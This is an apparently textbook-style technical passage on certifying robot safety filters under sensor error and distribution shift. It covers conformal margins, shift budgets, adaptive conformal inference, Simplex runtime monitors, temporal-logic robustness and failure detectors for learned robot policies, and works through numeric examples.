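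An attacker can also exploit the filter's caution. Suppose the robot has two distance sensors, and one of their readings may be false. If they read 4 m and 1 m, the filter has to assume 1 m. An attacker can therefore make the robot stand still by falsifying one reading to 0.5 m. The safety guarantee still holds, but the robot no longer does its job. With three sensors and at most one false reading, the median always lies between the two genuine readings, so the attacker can't hide a person or make the robot detect one who isn't there.

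A certified camera network has the same weakness, because any image with a wide certified interval slows the robot. Stopping may be acceptable for a delivery robot in a corridor, but not for a car on a motorway or a drone in the path of another aircraft.

Some attacks could succeed even with perfect inputs. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary task requests can lead humanoid robots into states where a filter with badly chosen parameters fails or no safe command remains.

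### Are the certified changes too small to matter?

Most certified pixel changes are far smaller than those caused by a passing cloud or a splash of mud. In the runway example, 0.021 is about five of 255 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A smoothing radius of 0.62 does not cover a single pixel turning from black to white, which is a change of length 1.

Even such small changes can have large physical effects. The pattern that steered the simulated aircraft off the runway was no stronger than the limit that GUARDIAN certified. A small certified radius also doesn't mean that the network fails just beyond it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* addresses the gap between what researchers can certify and what networks withstand in tests.

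The better approach is to match the disturbance limit to the sensor. The secure filter tolerates one completely false reading out of eight, and the pose method tolerates 3,072 completely wrong pixels. GUARDIAN's landmark example allows an error of 5 cm in each measured distance, which is meaningful for a real range sensor. These certificates cover physically relevant disturbances because the designers know much about the sensors or the objects.

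The objection largely holds for a high-resolution camera network that estimates the distance to any person in any street. A certified ε of 0.15 m may protect the robot from a faint adversarial pattern, but e still includes the error from low sun, which has to be measured in those conditions.

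## Does a margin calibrated on data survive a change of distribution?

An engineer can choose a margin for a perception network by recording test runs in real conditions, comparing the network's estimates with the truth, and finding a margin that would have covered the error in most of the runs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, guarantees that such a margin will cover the error in a new run with a chosen probability, without requiring a model of the network's errors. The guarantee holds only if later runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. New lighting or a new building can break this condition (an external shift). Changing the margin can also break it, because the robot then drives differently and visits other states (a policy-induced shift).

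### From recorded runs to a margin

Suppose the engineer records 200 approaches to a standing person and measures the true distance with a laser. The score of a run is the largest amount by which the network overestimated the distance at any moment of that run. The engineer accepts that a share α = 10% of future runs may exceed the margin. Split conformal prediction sorts the n = 200 scores from small to large and takes the one at rank

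k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ = ⌈0.9 × 201⌉ = 181,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 181st score is 0.2 m, the filter enforces v ≤ d̂ − 0.7, as in the earlier examples.

If the next run resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 181 is therefore 181/201, or 90.05%. Using the 180th score instead would give only 89.6%. This holds for any network, though an inaccurate one gets a larger margin. Because each score covers a whole run, the probability applies to the whole run. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 recorded runs, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

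The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have recorded. With 200 runs, the share of future runs that the 181st score really covers typically lies between 86% and 94%, and it is below 90% almost half the time. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore use a stricter rank,

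k = ⌈(1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))) n⌉.

With confidence 1 − δ, the margin from this particular calibration set then covers at least 90% of future runs. For δ = 10%, the square root is 0.076 and the rank rises to 196. The formula is convenient but conservative, since an exact binomial calculation gives the 186th score, provided no two scores are equal. The difference matters if the few worst runs were much worse than the rest.

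Both versions assume that the recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption. The engineer scores whole runs because successive images within a run depend on one another and are not exchangeable. If someone calibrates a robot in the morning and uses it in the evening, the evening run may not be exchangeable with the morning ones either.

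### Limiting the size of the excess

Split conformal prediction does not distinguish between a margin that 10% of runs exceed by 1 cm and one that 10% exceed by 1 m. Conformal risk control instead limits an average loss. If the loss is the distance by which a run exceeds the margin, the two margins have average losses of 0.1 cm and 10 cm.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* applies this to barrier functions. The robot predicts what the people around it will do and computes a predicted value B̂ of the barrier condition, where zero or more means that the condition holds. The true value B depends on what the people actually do. For a margin λ, the loss is

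max(0, |B − B̂| − λ).

The software uses simulated interactions to find the smallest λ whose average loss, plus a correction for limited data, is at most α. The filter then requires B̂ ≥ λ. A small network learns to choose λ based on the current situation, so that the robot is more cautious when people are hard to predict.

The data come from successive moments of an interaction, so they are not exchangeable. The method gives them decaying weights, and the bound on the expected loss becomes α + β, where β measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. According to the paper, β is difficult to compute. Converting the bound on the expected loss into a probability of safety also requires a larger margin. For a failure probability of 1% per step with α = 0.01, the theorem subtracts a further (α + β)/0.01 = 1 + 100β from B̂, whereas the deployment algorithm subtracts only λ. In the experiments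 h is the squared distance minus 1, so it equals 3 when the robot is 2 m from a person. With a decay rate of 1, the extra term would equal a third of that value even if β were zero.

In 500 simulated runs through a crowd, the robot with the adaptive margin collided in 3.0% and reached its goal in 84.8%. With an ordinary barrier filter, it collided in 38.8% and reached its goal in 96.4%. A fixed conformal margin did worse than the adaptive one on both measures, with collisions in 10.2% of runs and goals reached in 31.6%. The paper reports that the robot did not quite meet its 99% target and that the method will perform worse if the distribution shifts. Some shift is already present, because the calibration runs use a filter without the conformal margin and the pedestrian data come from people walking where there was no robot.

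### A calibrated margin that makes a safe robot unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly this can go with a robot whose state is a single number x. The robot is safe as long as x ≥ 0. The engineer's model is x' = u, but the true motion is

x' = −(1 + x)u,

so the model error has size (2 + x)|u|. During calibration, the robot starts somewhere between 0 and 1 and always receives the command u = −0.3. According to the model, this drives it towards the edge. In reality x grows, and every calibration run is safe.

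The score of a run is its largest model error, which occurs at the end of the run because x is largest there. For runs of two seconds and α = 10%, the exact 90% quantile is

r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

The engineer puts this margin into the robust barrier condition, which subtracts the largest expected effect of the model error. With a decay rate of 0.5, the condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34, so the filter issues a command of at least 0.84 for every x between 0 and 1. According to the model, this moves the robot away from the edge, but the real robot moves towards it. Although all the calibration runs were safe, every later run with this margin leaves the safe set. Even the run from x = 1, the farthest starting point, leaves it after 0.63 seconds. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, almost twice the margin.

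A model with a reversed control direction is an extreme case, and an engineer who compared one recorded run with the model would notice the reversal. But the circular dependence that caused the failure is general. The margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states and commands occur, and these determine the errors from which the engineer computed the margin. In this example, the filter would have kept the robot safe without a margin, because it would never have issued a positive command.

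The feedback between the margin and the model error can also make a robot too cautious. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested a simulated drone, a large margin made it brake sharply in front of areas that the filter closed off. The drone's simple model ignores damping, so the sharp braking increased the model error, which then seemed to justify a large margin. With a margin calibrated only once, the drone got stuck between the obstacles.

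### A shift budget for every update

The remedy is to change the margin in rounds and to allow, in each round, for the shift that the change itself will cause. In round j, the engineer runs the robot with the current margin r_j, records new runs, and computes a threshold q_j from them with the stricter rank. This threshold is valid for the current controller only. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the score of any run by at most κ. The next margin is then large enough if

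r_(j+1) ≥ q_j + κ|r_(j+1) − r_j|.

The last term is the shift budget. The unknown margin appears on both sides, but for κ below 1 the smallest solution is simple:

- if q_j ≥ r_j, the new margin is r_j + (q_j − r_j)/(1 − κ);
- if q_j < r_j, the new margin is r_j − (r_j − q_j)/(1 + κ).

Whether the rule raises or lowers the margin, it sets the new margin above the threshold calculated from the data. With κ = 0.3 and a margin of 2.75, a threshold of 2.25 lowers the margin to 2.37, and a threshold of 3.25 raises it to 3.46. If κ is 1 or more, the error may grow as fast as the margin, so no increase is certain to be enough. In the example with the reversed model, κ is at least 2, so this remedy doesn't apply.

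With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set, at least a fraction 1 − α of the runs in the next round stay in the safe set throughout. The same argument applies to Lyapunov functions, where the guarantee is that the state approaches the target at a stated exponential rate. Hsu and Tsukamoto had proposed conformal margins for both kinds of controller in 2025, but did not account for the distribution shift.

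The rounds converge under a stricter condition, κ < 1/3. Let r* be the margin that exactly covers the errors the controller makes when it uses r*. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the margin's distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3, and it is 6/7 at κ = 0.3.

The guarantee assumes that the starting states come from the same distribution in every round and that the world does not change between rounds, so it does not cover external shifts. It also applies to each round separately. If each round has a δ = 5% risk of a misleading calibration set, the risks add up to 100% over 20 rounds, so summing them gives no guarantee for all the rounds together.

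### The maze test and the choice of κ

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. Near each obstacle, a swirl that the model leaves out deflects the robot. Each of the 20 rounds used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation, with a target of 90%. The final round gave these results:

| Margin | Final value | Runs with model error within the margin | Runs without a collision |
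|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round, no shift budget | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with a shift budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The three margins differ by only 6%, but the coverage differs by a third, so the errors in many runs must be close to the margin. Only the method with the shift budget met the target, but the robot did not collide under any of the three. The filter allows for an error that points straight at the obstacle, and a larger error does no harm if it points elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports the claim about coverage but gives no evidence that the shift budget prevents collisions that would occur with ordinary recalibration.

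In a second test, with an inverted pendulum, the distribution shift hardly mattered. A single calibration gave a margin of 0.5271, and the iterative method gave 0.5282. Both margins stabilised every run, whereas only 36% of runs met the stability bound without a margin.

The guarantee requires κ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the maze, 0.6 for the quadcopter and 0.8 for the pendulum, and list these values as parameters without deriving them. Only the maze value satisfies the convergence condition. The pendulum's margin still settled, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

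The paper does contain a formula for κ, which grows exponentially with the length of the run. Imagine two robots that start at the same point with slightly different controllers. The different commands move them apart. From then on they are in different places, which changes their commands and their motion further. If L_x and L_u are the largest rates at which the motion changes with the state and the command, and L_π is the largest rate at which the command changes with the state, the distance between the robots after time T can be as large as

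(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1) × (difference between the controllers), with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

In the maze, the command changes by at least 0.6 m/s per metre and a run lasts 12 seconds, so the exponential is at least e^7.2, or about 1,300. Near the strongest swirls, the model error changes by up to half as much as the command, so the formula gives a κ in the hundreds.

This is far too pessimistic for the maze, because the formula ignores the direction in which the controller reacts. The maze controller pulls the robot towards one goal, which brings neighbouring paths together, but the formula treats this pull as if it drove them apart. The true κ may well be near 0.3, but the theorem doesn't establish this, so the guarantee is conditional on a chosen value. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, which reduces the confidence of the guarantee somewhat. That is probably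 the only practical way for a robot with long missions.

### When the world changes

An external shift doesn't depend on the margin, so making smaller updates to the margin cannot limit it. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs were backlit, and the margin of 0.2 m failed in 5% of the normally lit runs and 55% of the backlit ones, or 10% overall. If the robot then moves to a building with large windows, where half the runs are backlit, the failure rate rises to 30%, although the network and the controller are the same.

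If the engineer knows the new proportions, weighting can correct the margin. The engineer weights each recorded run by the density ratio, which is the probability of its conditions in the new place divided by their probability in the recorded data. This ratio is 5 for backlit runs and 0.56 for the others. The 20 backlit runs then carry half the total weight, and the engineer sets the new margin to cover 90% of the weighted scores. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this restores the guarantee when the ratios are exact. The estimate becomes less precise, because the 200 weighted runs give only about as much precision as 72 unweighted ones.

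Weighting assumes that the network's errors in backlit scenes are the same in both buildings and that only the proportion of such scenes has changed. It can't help with conditions that never occurred during calibration, because there are no runs to weight. For camera images, the ratios are unknown, so the engineer has to estimate them, for instance with a classifier that tells old images from new ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that errors in this estimate can reduce coverage.

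A designer who doesn't know how the world will change can instead guard against every distribution within a set distance of the old one (an ambiguity set), as in the earlier examples with a wrong noise model. A simple measure to calculate with is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most 5 percentage points, a margin that fails in 5% of old runs fails in at most 10% of new ones. To keep the failure rate to 10%, the designer therefore takes the 191st score instead of the 181st. If the distance can be 10 points or more, no finite margin guarantees a failure rate of at most 10%.

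The move to the building with large windows raised the failure rate by 20 points, so the distance between the two distributions was at least 20 points. A worst-case set that included this change would have forced the robot to stand still, whereas weighting could have handled it with the recorded data. Someone also has to justify the size of the set, as with the noise models.

### Correcting the margin after each error

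Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. Like the long-run average update in the first section, it corrects a setting after every step. Here the setting is the level at which the software reads the next margin from the past scores:

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where α is the target, η a step size, and err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the past scores, so an error lowers α_t and makes the margin larger. If α_t falls below zero, the margin is infinite, and if it rises above 1, the margin is zero. For any sequence of data, the average error rate after T steps differs from α by at most a constant divided by T.

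In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use this rule in a method called ACoFi to decide when a robot should abandon its task. A network predicts the robot's safety value after its next command, and the robot switches to a learned safe policy if the prediction is below a threshold. At the next step, the software compares the prediction with the value the network computes from the new camera image. The threshold rises if the predictions have been too high and falls if they have been reliable.

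A long-run average error rate permits a cluster of errors. ACoFi's experiments use α = 20% and η = 0.05, so each step without an error raises α_t by 0.01 and each error lowers it by 0.04. Suppose α_t starts at 0.2 and the robot drives down an empty corridor for 80 steps with perfect predictions. By then α_t has reached 1 and the margin is zero. A person now appears, and the network overestimates the safety value by the same amount at every step. The margin stays too small for the next 20 steps. This gives 20 errors in 100 steps, exactly the target rate, but all of them happen near the person. At ten steps a second, the errors last two seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 2 m.

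The cluster of errors comes when the margin is already reduced, because the margin shrank during the quiet stretch before it. A larger step size would shorten the cluster, but it would also make the margin shrink faster in the empty corridor. The theorem permits up to 137 errors over a run of 600 steps. An error isn't necessarily a collision, and a robot with a high safety value can survive many errors.

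A more serious limit is that the "true" value with which ACoFi compares each prediction comes from the same learned value function one step later. If the network does not detect a glass door in either image, the two values agree and the software records no error. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and do not claim that the learned safe policy is itself safe.

In tests on a simulated car that steers by images, a fixed threshold let the learned safety value fall too low in an average of 1.2 of about 600 steps under familiar conditions, and ACoFi in none. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, the averages were 3.4 steps with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. All the cars reached their goals. In a harder environment with movable obstacles, the number of such steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with the fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending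 on α. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached from 5.9 to about one. Adapting the threshold helped, but all these counts rely on the learned value, so they leave out any danger it fails to detect.

### Learning the change during operation

A robot can relearn its model as well as enlarge the margin. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a 38-gram drone that flies a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. A neural network learns the difference between the drone's simple model and its measured motion, with no training before the flight. The software updates the network twice a second and the conformal bound on its remaining error ten times a second. The barrier filter uses the latest network and bound to compute 100 commands a second. The bound is wide and the drone keeps its distance from the obstacles while the network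 predicts the wind's effect poorly, and the bound shrinks as the predictions improve.

The conformal bound gives each measurement ρ times the weight of the next newer one, with ρ < 1. This helps when the wind changes, but the stated probability holds in full only if the wind changes slowly compared with how fast the weights decay. A strict target also requires slow decay. For an error rate of α, ρ must exceed 1 − α, because otherwise there are too few recent measurements to support a finite bound. At 99%, ρ must exceed 0.99, so a measurement loses half its weight only after at least 69 newer ones. With ten measurements a second, that takes about seven seconds, but a gust can arrive within one second. Pan and colleagues also assume limits on how fast the drone's dynamics and trajectory can change, which is plausible for wind but much less so for a collision or a broken propeller.

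### Staying close to the data

A controller can avoid some shifts by not entering unfamiliar states. Lyapunov density models, which Katie Kang and colleagues introduced in 2022, build this into the choice of commands. A density model estimates how common each combination of state and command was in the training data. It is not enough to choose a common combination at every step, since a familiar command can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar. The method therefore trains a function that looks ahead:

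G(x, u) = max(−log p(x, u), min over u' of G(x_next, u')),

where p is the density and x_next is the state that follows. In words, G measures the least familiar situation that the robot will encounter if it applies u now and then steers as well as possible to stay near the data. If the controller uses only commands with G ≤ −log c, the density along its path never falls below c. The learned safety value from the first section has the same structure, with clearance in place of familiarity.

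This addresses the cause of policy-induced shift, though it leaves two gaps. High density suggests that a learned model is accurate but doesn't bound its error, so the designer still needs a calibrated margin. The density model and G are also learned, and they may be wrong in rarely visited states. Although a robot can avoid an unfamiliar ramp, the method can't help with most external shifts, such as a change in daylight, because the robot's actions don't affect them.

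Robots that plan with a latent world model, which predicts compressed camera images, can use the same idea. UNISafe, a 2025 method by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, calibrates a limit on the world model's uncertainty before deployment and treats any situation above that limit as a failure to avoid. Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a robot out of places that are new but harmless. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also covers latent world models. With any such model, calibration in the compressed space can miss an object that the compression removed.

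### What has to be assumed

No calculation on old data can protect a robot against every possible new environment. Whatever finite margin an engineer fixes in advance, the robot might next work in a building where the network's errors are the same as before, or in one where the network always overestimates distances by 10 cm more than the margin. The calibration data are identical in both cases, so they can't show which building the robot is about to enter, and only a robot that never approaches anyone is safe in both.

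A guarantee therefore needs information beyond the calibration data. The engineer may know the new conditions or a limit on how much they differ from the old ones. Alternatively, the robot may learn of its errors after making them, but then the guarantee holds only on average.

| Method | Assumption about the shift | Form of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | None occurs | Probabilistic, for a whole run |
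| Conformal risk control with barrier functions | Small and gradual | Probabilistic, for each step |
| Iterative updates with a shift budget | Only the controller changes, with a known limit on its effect | Probabilistic, for a whole run in each round |
| Weighting by density ratios | Known ratios; calibration included all the new conditions | Probabilistic, for a whole run |
| Worst-case ambiguity set | Stays within a known distance | Probabilistic, for every distribution in the set |
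| ACoFi | None, but the learned value must be right | Long-run average |
| Neural Barriers | Slow compared with the memory; smooth dynamics | Probabilistic |
| Lyapunov density model | The world stays the same; density and dynamics are right | Worst-case bound on unfamiliarity, not on error |

When a robot moves to a known new place, testing the old margin there is often easier than justifying any of these assumptions. By the same formula as for sampled value functions, 29 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the margin covers at least 90% of runs there, and 299 give the same confidence for 99% of runs. The runs have to use the final controller, since otherwise they leave out the policy-induced shift, and someone has to measure the true distances. A test in June can't show how well the network performs in low winter sun, so the robot also needs a way to detect during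 operation that conditions have changed.

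## What can a runtime monitor catch, and what must happen when it does?

A runtime monitor can detect that a corridor is darker than any in the calibration data, that the brakes have weakened, or that a person is too close. But an alarm prevents nothing by itself, and it may come when the robot has no safe command left. Engineers therefore design the monitor together with the fallback controller that takes over after an alarm.

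### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It combines a capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, with a simple fallback controller that has its own safety proof, and a monitor that switches between them. In every control cycle:

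1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the robot could reach before the next check if it carried out this command.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from all of these states, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.
4. The fallback controller stays in charge until the robot is well inside the safe region again. Returning too early causes the chattering described earlier, so this step needs hysteresis or a dwell time.

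*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback controller can start there and keep the robot in recoverable states from then on, without breaking any safety limit. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state and shows that it is still in one after each cycle, either because the monitor approved the command or because the fallback controller acted in time. The proof holds whatever the unverified controller does, as long as every alarm comes while the robot is still in a recoverable state.

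### The last moment for an alarm

Suppose the robot drives towards a person at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.3 s to detect the danger and apply the brakes, and then brakes at 2 m/s². It travels

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.45 + 0.56 ≈ 1.0 m

before it stops. At 3 m/s it would need about 3.2 m. To stay 0.5 m from a person who stands still, the robot must therefore start this sequence at least 1.51 m away. If the distance estimate can be 0.2 m too large and the monitor checks ten times a second, it has to switch at an estimate of about 1.86 m, because the robot can travel another 0.15 m between two checks. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the threshold rises to about 3 m. Even then the guarantee is only that the robot has stopped by the time the person is 0.5 m away.

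For more complex robots, finding the recoverable states is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a fixed ellipsoid is quick to check but overly cautious for nonlinear systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes an autonomous vehicle's reachable set while it drives. The monitor switches controllers if this set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

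The fallback controller doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes software that simulates the backup manoeuvre during operation, and the robot can always revert to the last trajectory that passed the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that runtime checks can replace verification of the fallback controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The proof depends on the model the software uses for its checks.

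### Four things to monitor

The distance threshold is a check on the robot's state, but a monitor can also check whether the robot's behaviour over time follows a rule, whether the assumptions behind a proof hold, or how familiar the sensor data look.

| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State | The estimated distance to the person falls below 1.86 m | A person whom the sensors do not detect |
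| Rule about behaviour over time | The robot comes close and does not slow down soon enough | Hazards that the rule does not mention |
| Assumptions of the proof | The robot brakes at less than 2 m/s² | Assumptions that nobody can measure during operation |
| Familiarity of the input | The image is unlike the training images | Wrong estimates from ordinary-looking images |

Assumption monitors can warn long before danger arises. Suppose a robot measures its braking during an ordinary stop on a wet floor and gets only 1.2 m/s². It would need 1.39 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so the monitor can lower the top speed to 1.24 m/s, which brings the stopping distance back to 1.0 m. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends this idea to systems with many parts. Each part has a contract stating what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees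 in return, and the software checks these contracts at runtime.

The most important assumption for a learned-risk controller is the bound on the estimation error. The robot can't check this bound directly because it doesn't know the true distance, but it can compare two sensors. If a camera network is accurate to within 0.2 m and a lidar to within 0.02 m, a difference of more than 0.22 m between their readings proves that at least one bound is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both bounds hold, since both sensors may have missed the same glass door.

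### Robustness of a temporal-logic rule

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, expresses rules about behaviour over time as formulas. The robustness of a formula measures how clearly a recorded run satisfies it, and is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For the condition d ≥ 0.5, the robustness at one moment is d − 0.5. The operator "always" takes the minimum of these values over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

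Suppose a robot must follow two rules near a person. Rule A requires the distance d between them to be at least 0.5 m at all times. Rule B requires that, whenever d is below 1.2 m, the robot's speed v is 0.5 m/s or less at some point in the next half second.

| Time | d | v | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.1 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 | 0.1 |
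| 1.5 s | 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 s | 0.55 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 | at least 0.3 |

The minimum of each column gives a robustness of 0.05 for rule A and 0.1 for rule B, so the run satisfies both. Another run also satisfies a rule if its values always differ from this run's by less than that rule's robustness. A robustness of 0.05 is therefore too small to confirm rule A if d is an estimate with an error of up to 0.2 m. Rule B combines metres with metres per second, so a designer would normally rescale the two quantities before comparing them.

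At 1.0 s the monitor can't yet evaluate rule B, which depends on the speed at 1.5 s. If the robot had slowed only to 0.6 m/s by then, the robustness would be −0.1 and the monitor would raise an alarm, but the robot would already be 0.65 m from the person. It needs 0.27 m to stop from that speed, so it would end up 0.38 m away and break rule A as well.

### Predicting a violation

A predictive monitor predicts the rest of the run and computes the robustness of the predicted motion. In 2023 Lars Lindemann and colleagues combined such predictions with conformal prediction, which uses recorded runs to find a margin c such that the predicted robustness exceeds the true robustness by more than c in at most a fraction δ of runs. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is at most c. If the predicted robustness is 0.3 m and c is 0.2 m, it raises no alarm.

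The error rate δ limits the share of all runs that break the rule without an alarm, not the share of failures that the monitor misses. With δ = 5%, the guarantee allows 50 silent failures in 1,000 runs, so if only 20 runs break the rule, a monitor that misses all 20 still satisfies it. The bound is useful only if δ is well below the failure rate without a monitor. It also covers only a prediction made at one set time, so a monitor that repeats its prediction throughout the run needs to be calibrated jointly over all those times.

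Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that predictive monitors of this kind require exchangeable data. A fallback controller can break this condition when it hands control back, because the robot may then be in a state it never reached in the calibration runs.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data. This difference is only an indirect sign of error in the network's estimate, which is what matters for safety. A monitor that stops the robot for every unfamiliar image would stop it for a person in a bright yellow raincoat, even if the network estimates the distance to that person accurately, but not for a glass door that looks like an open corridor.

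Yun and Azizan (2026), in *ATOM-CBF*, use unfamiliarity to adjust the error margin instead of stopping the robot. They start with the measurement-robust barrier condition, which needs a bound ε on the estimation error. An uncertainty module gives each measurement y a score Unc(y), which should be high for unfamiliar data. On labelled calibration data, the software finds the largest ratio φ between the actual error and the score, separately for each state variable. During operation the error margin is

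ε(y) = ‖φ · Unc(y)‖.

If the score doubles, the margin doubles. The method doesn't need true distances from the new environment, but it assumes that the error grows no faster than the score. Nothing guarantees this for unfamiliar data, and Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety.

They tested the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. Its network had learned to locate round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m, and then encountered squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. One version scored uncertainty by the disagreement among five separately trained networks (an ensemble). The other used SCOD, which compares how sensitive a single network is to the new input with its sensitivity on the training data. Each filter controlled 1,000 runs:

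| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar scans better than SCOD did, but it made the controller worse. Its scores rose so sharply that the margin blocked the car in two thirds of the runs.

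With SCOD, the true distance fell within the distance margin in only 21% of the time steps, so the error bound that the barrier proof needs must have failed most of the time. Even so, no run ended in a collision. This may be because a wrong estimate causes a collision only if it makes the robot steer or drive the wrong way. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs suggest a collision rate below 0.3% for obstacles like these, but they don't extend the proof to other obstacles.

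The calibration step also leaves out the most worrying scans, those on which the network is confident but wrong. Yun and Azizan discard scans with unusual uncertainty scores because a few have a score near zero despite a real error, and would inflate φ. This left 34,076 of 40,000 scans. When they kept nearly all 40,000, φ for the distance more than doubled and the success rate fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

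In another simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera walked towards a cube in dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs when it used the ordinary filter and in none when it used either adaptive margin. The test had no goal for the robot to reach, so it doesn't show how much useful motion the robot lost.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

Robots that fold towels or stack blocks often use a policy learned from human demonstrations. Vision-language-action models are larger policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for many tasks. Failure detectors for these policies check for signs that a run will not complete its task.

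*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. One network learns what observations look like in those runs, and conformal prediction sets a threshold that changes during the run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of next movements is also uncertain. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model, using both successful and failed runs, and tests it on tasks outside its training data.

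| Detector | Tests | Detection | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Four simulated tasks, two on a real two-armed robot | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot | On average before a successful run would have ended |
| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Three simulated and two real tasks | 91% of failures; alarms also in 35% of successful runs | After 30% of the maximum run length |
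| *SAFE* | Two simulated benchmarks, 13 tasks on a real arm | ROC-AUC 78 on unseen simulated tasks, at most 64 on unseen real ones | Sometimes before the failure that a human observer marked |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs the monitor flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag, so guessing gives 50%. ROC-AUC is the probability, in percent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, and guessing also gives 50%. The FAIL-Detect figures average the results of the best-performing score in each setting, and a designer would not know beforehand which score that is.

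These detectors' conformal thresholds are set from successful runs and limit false alarms, whereas the predictive monitor described above limits missed failures. Römer and colleagues state that their bound does not cover missed failures. The version in the table uses a more sensitive threshold that lacks even the false-alarm guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs, and its alarms came later in the run. The tests included changed objects and positions, which the bound doesn't cover.

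A monitor calibrated on only a few runs can have a false alarm rate well above the stated one. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task to set a 5% false alarm rate, so the threshold is the highest score among the 19. The rate averages 5% across possible sets of calibration runs, but there is a 14% chance that the threshold from any one set flags more than 10% of future successful runs.

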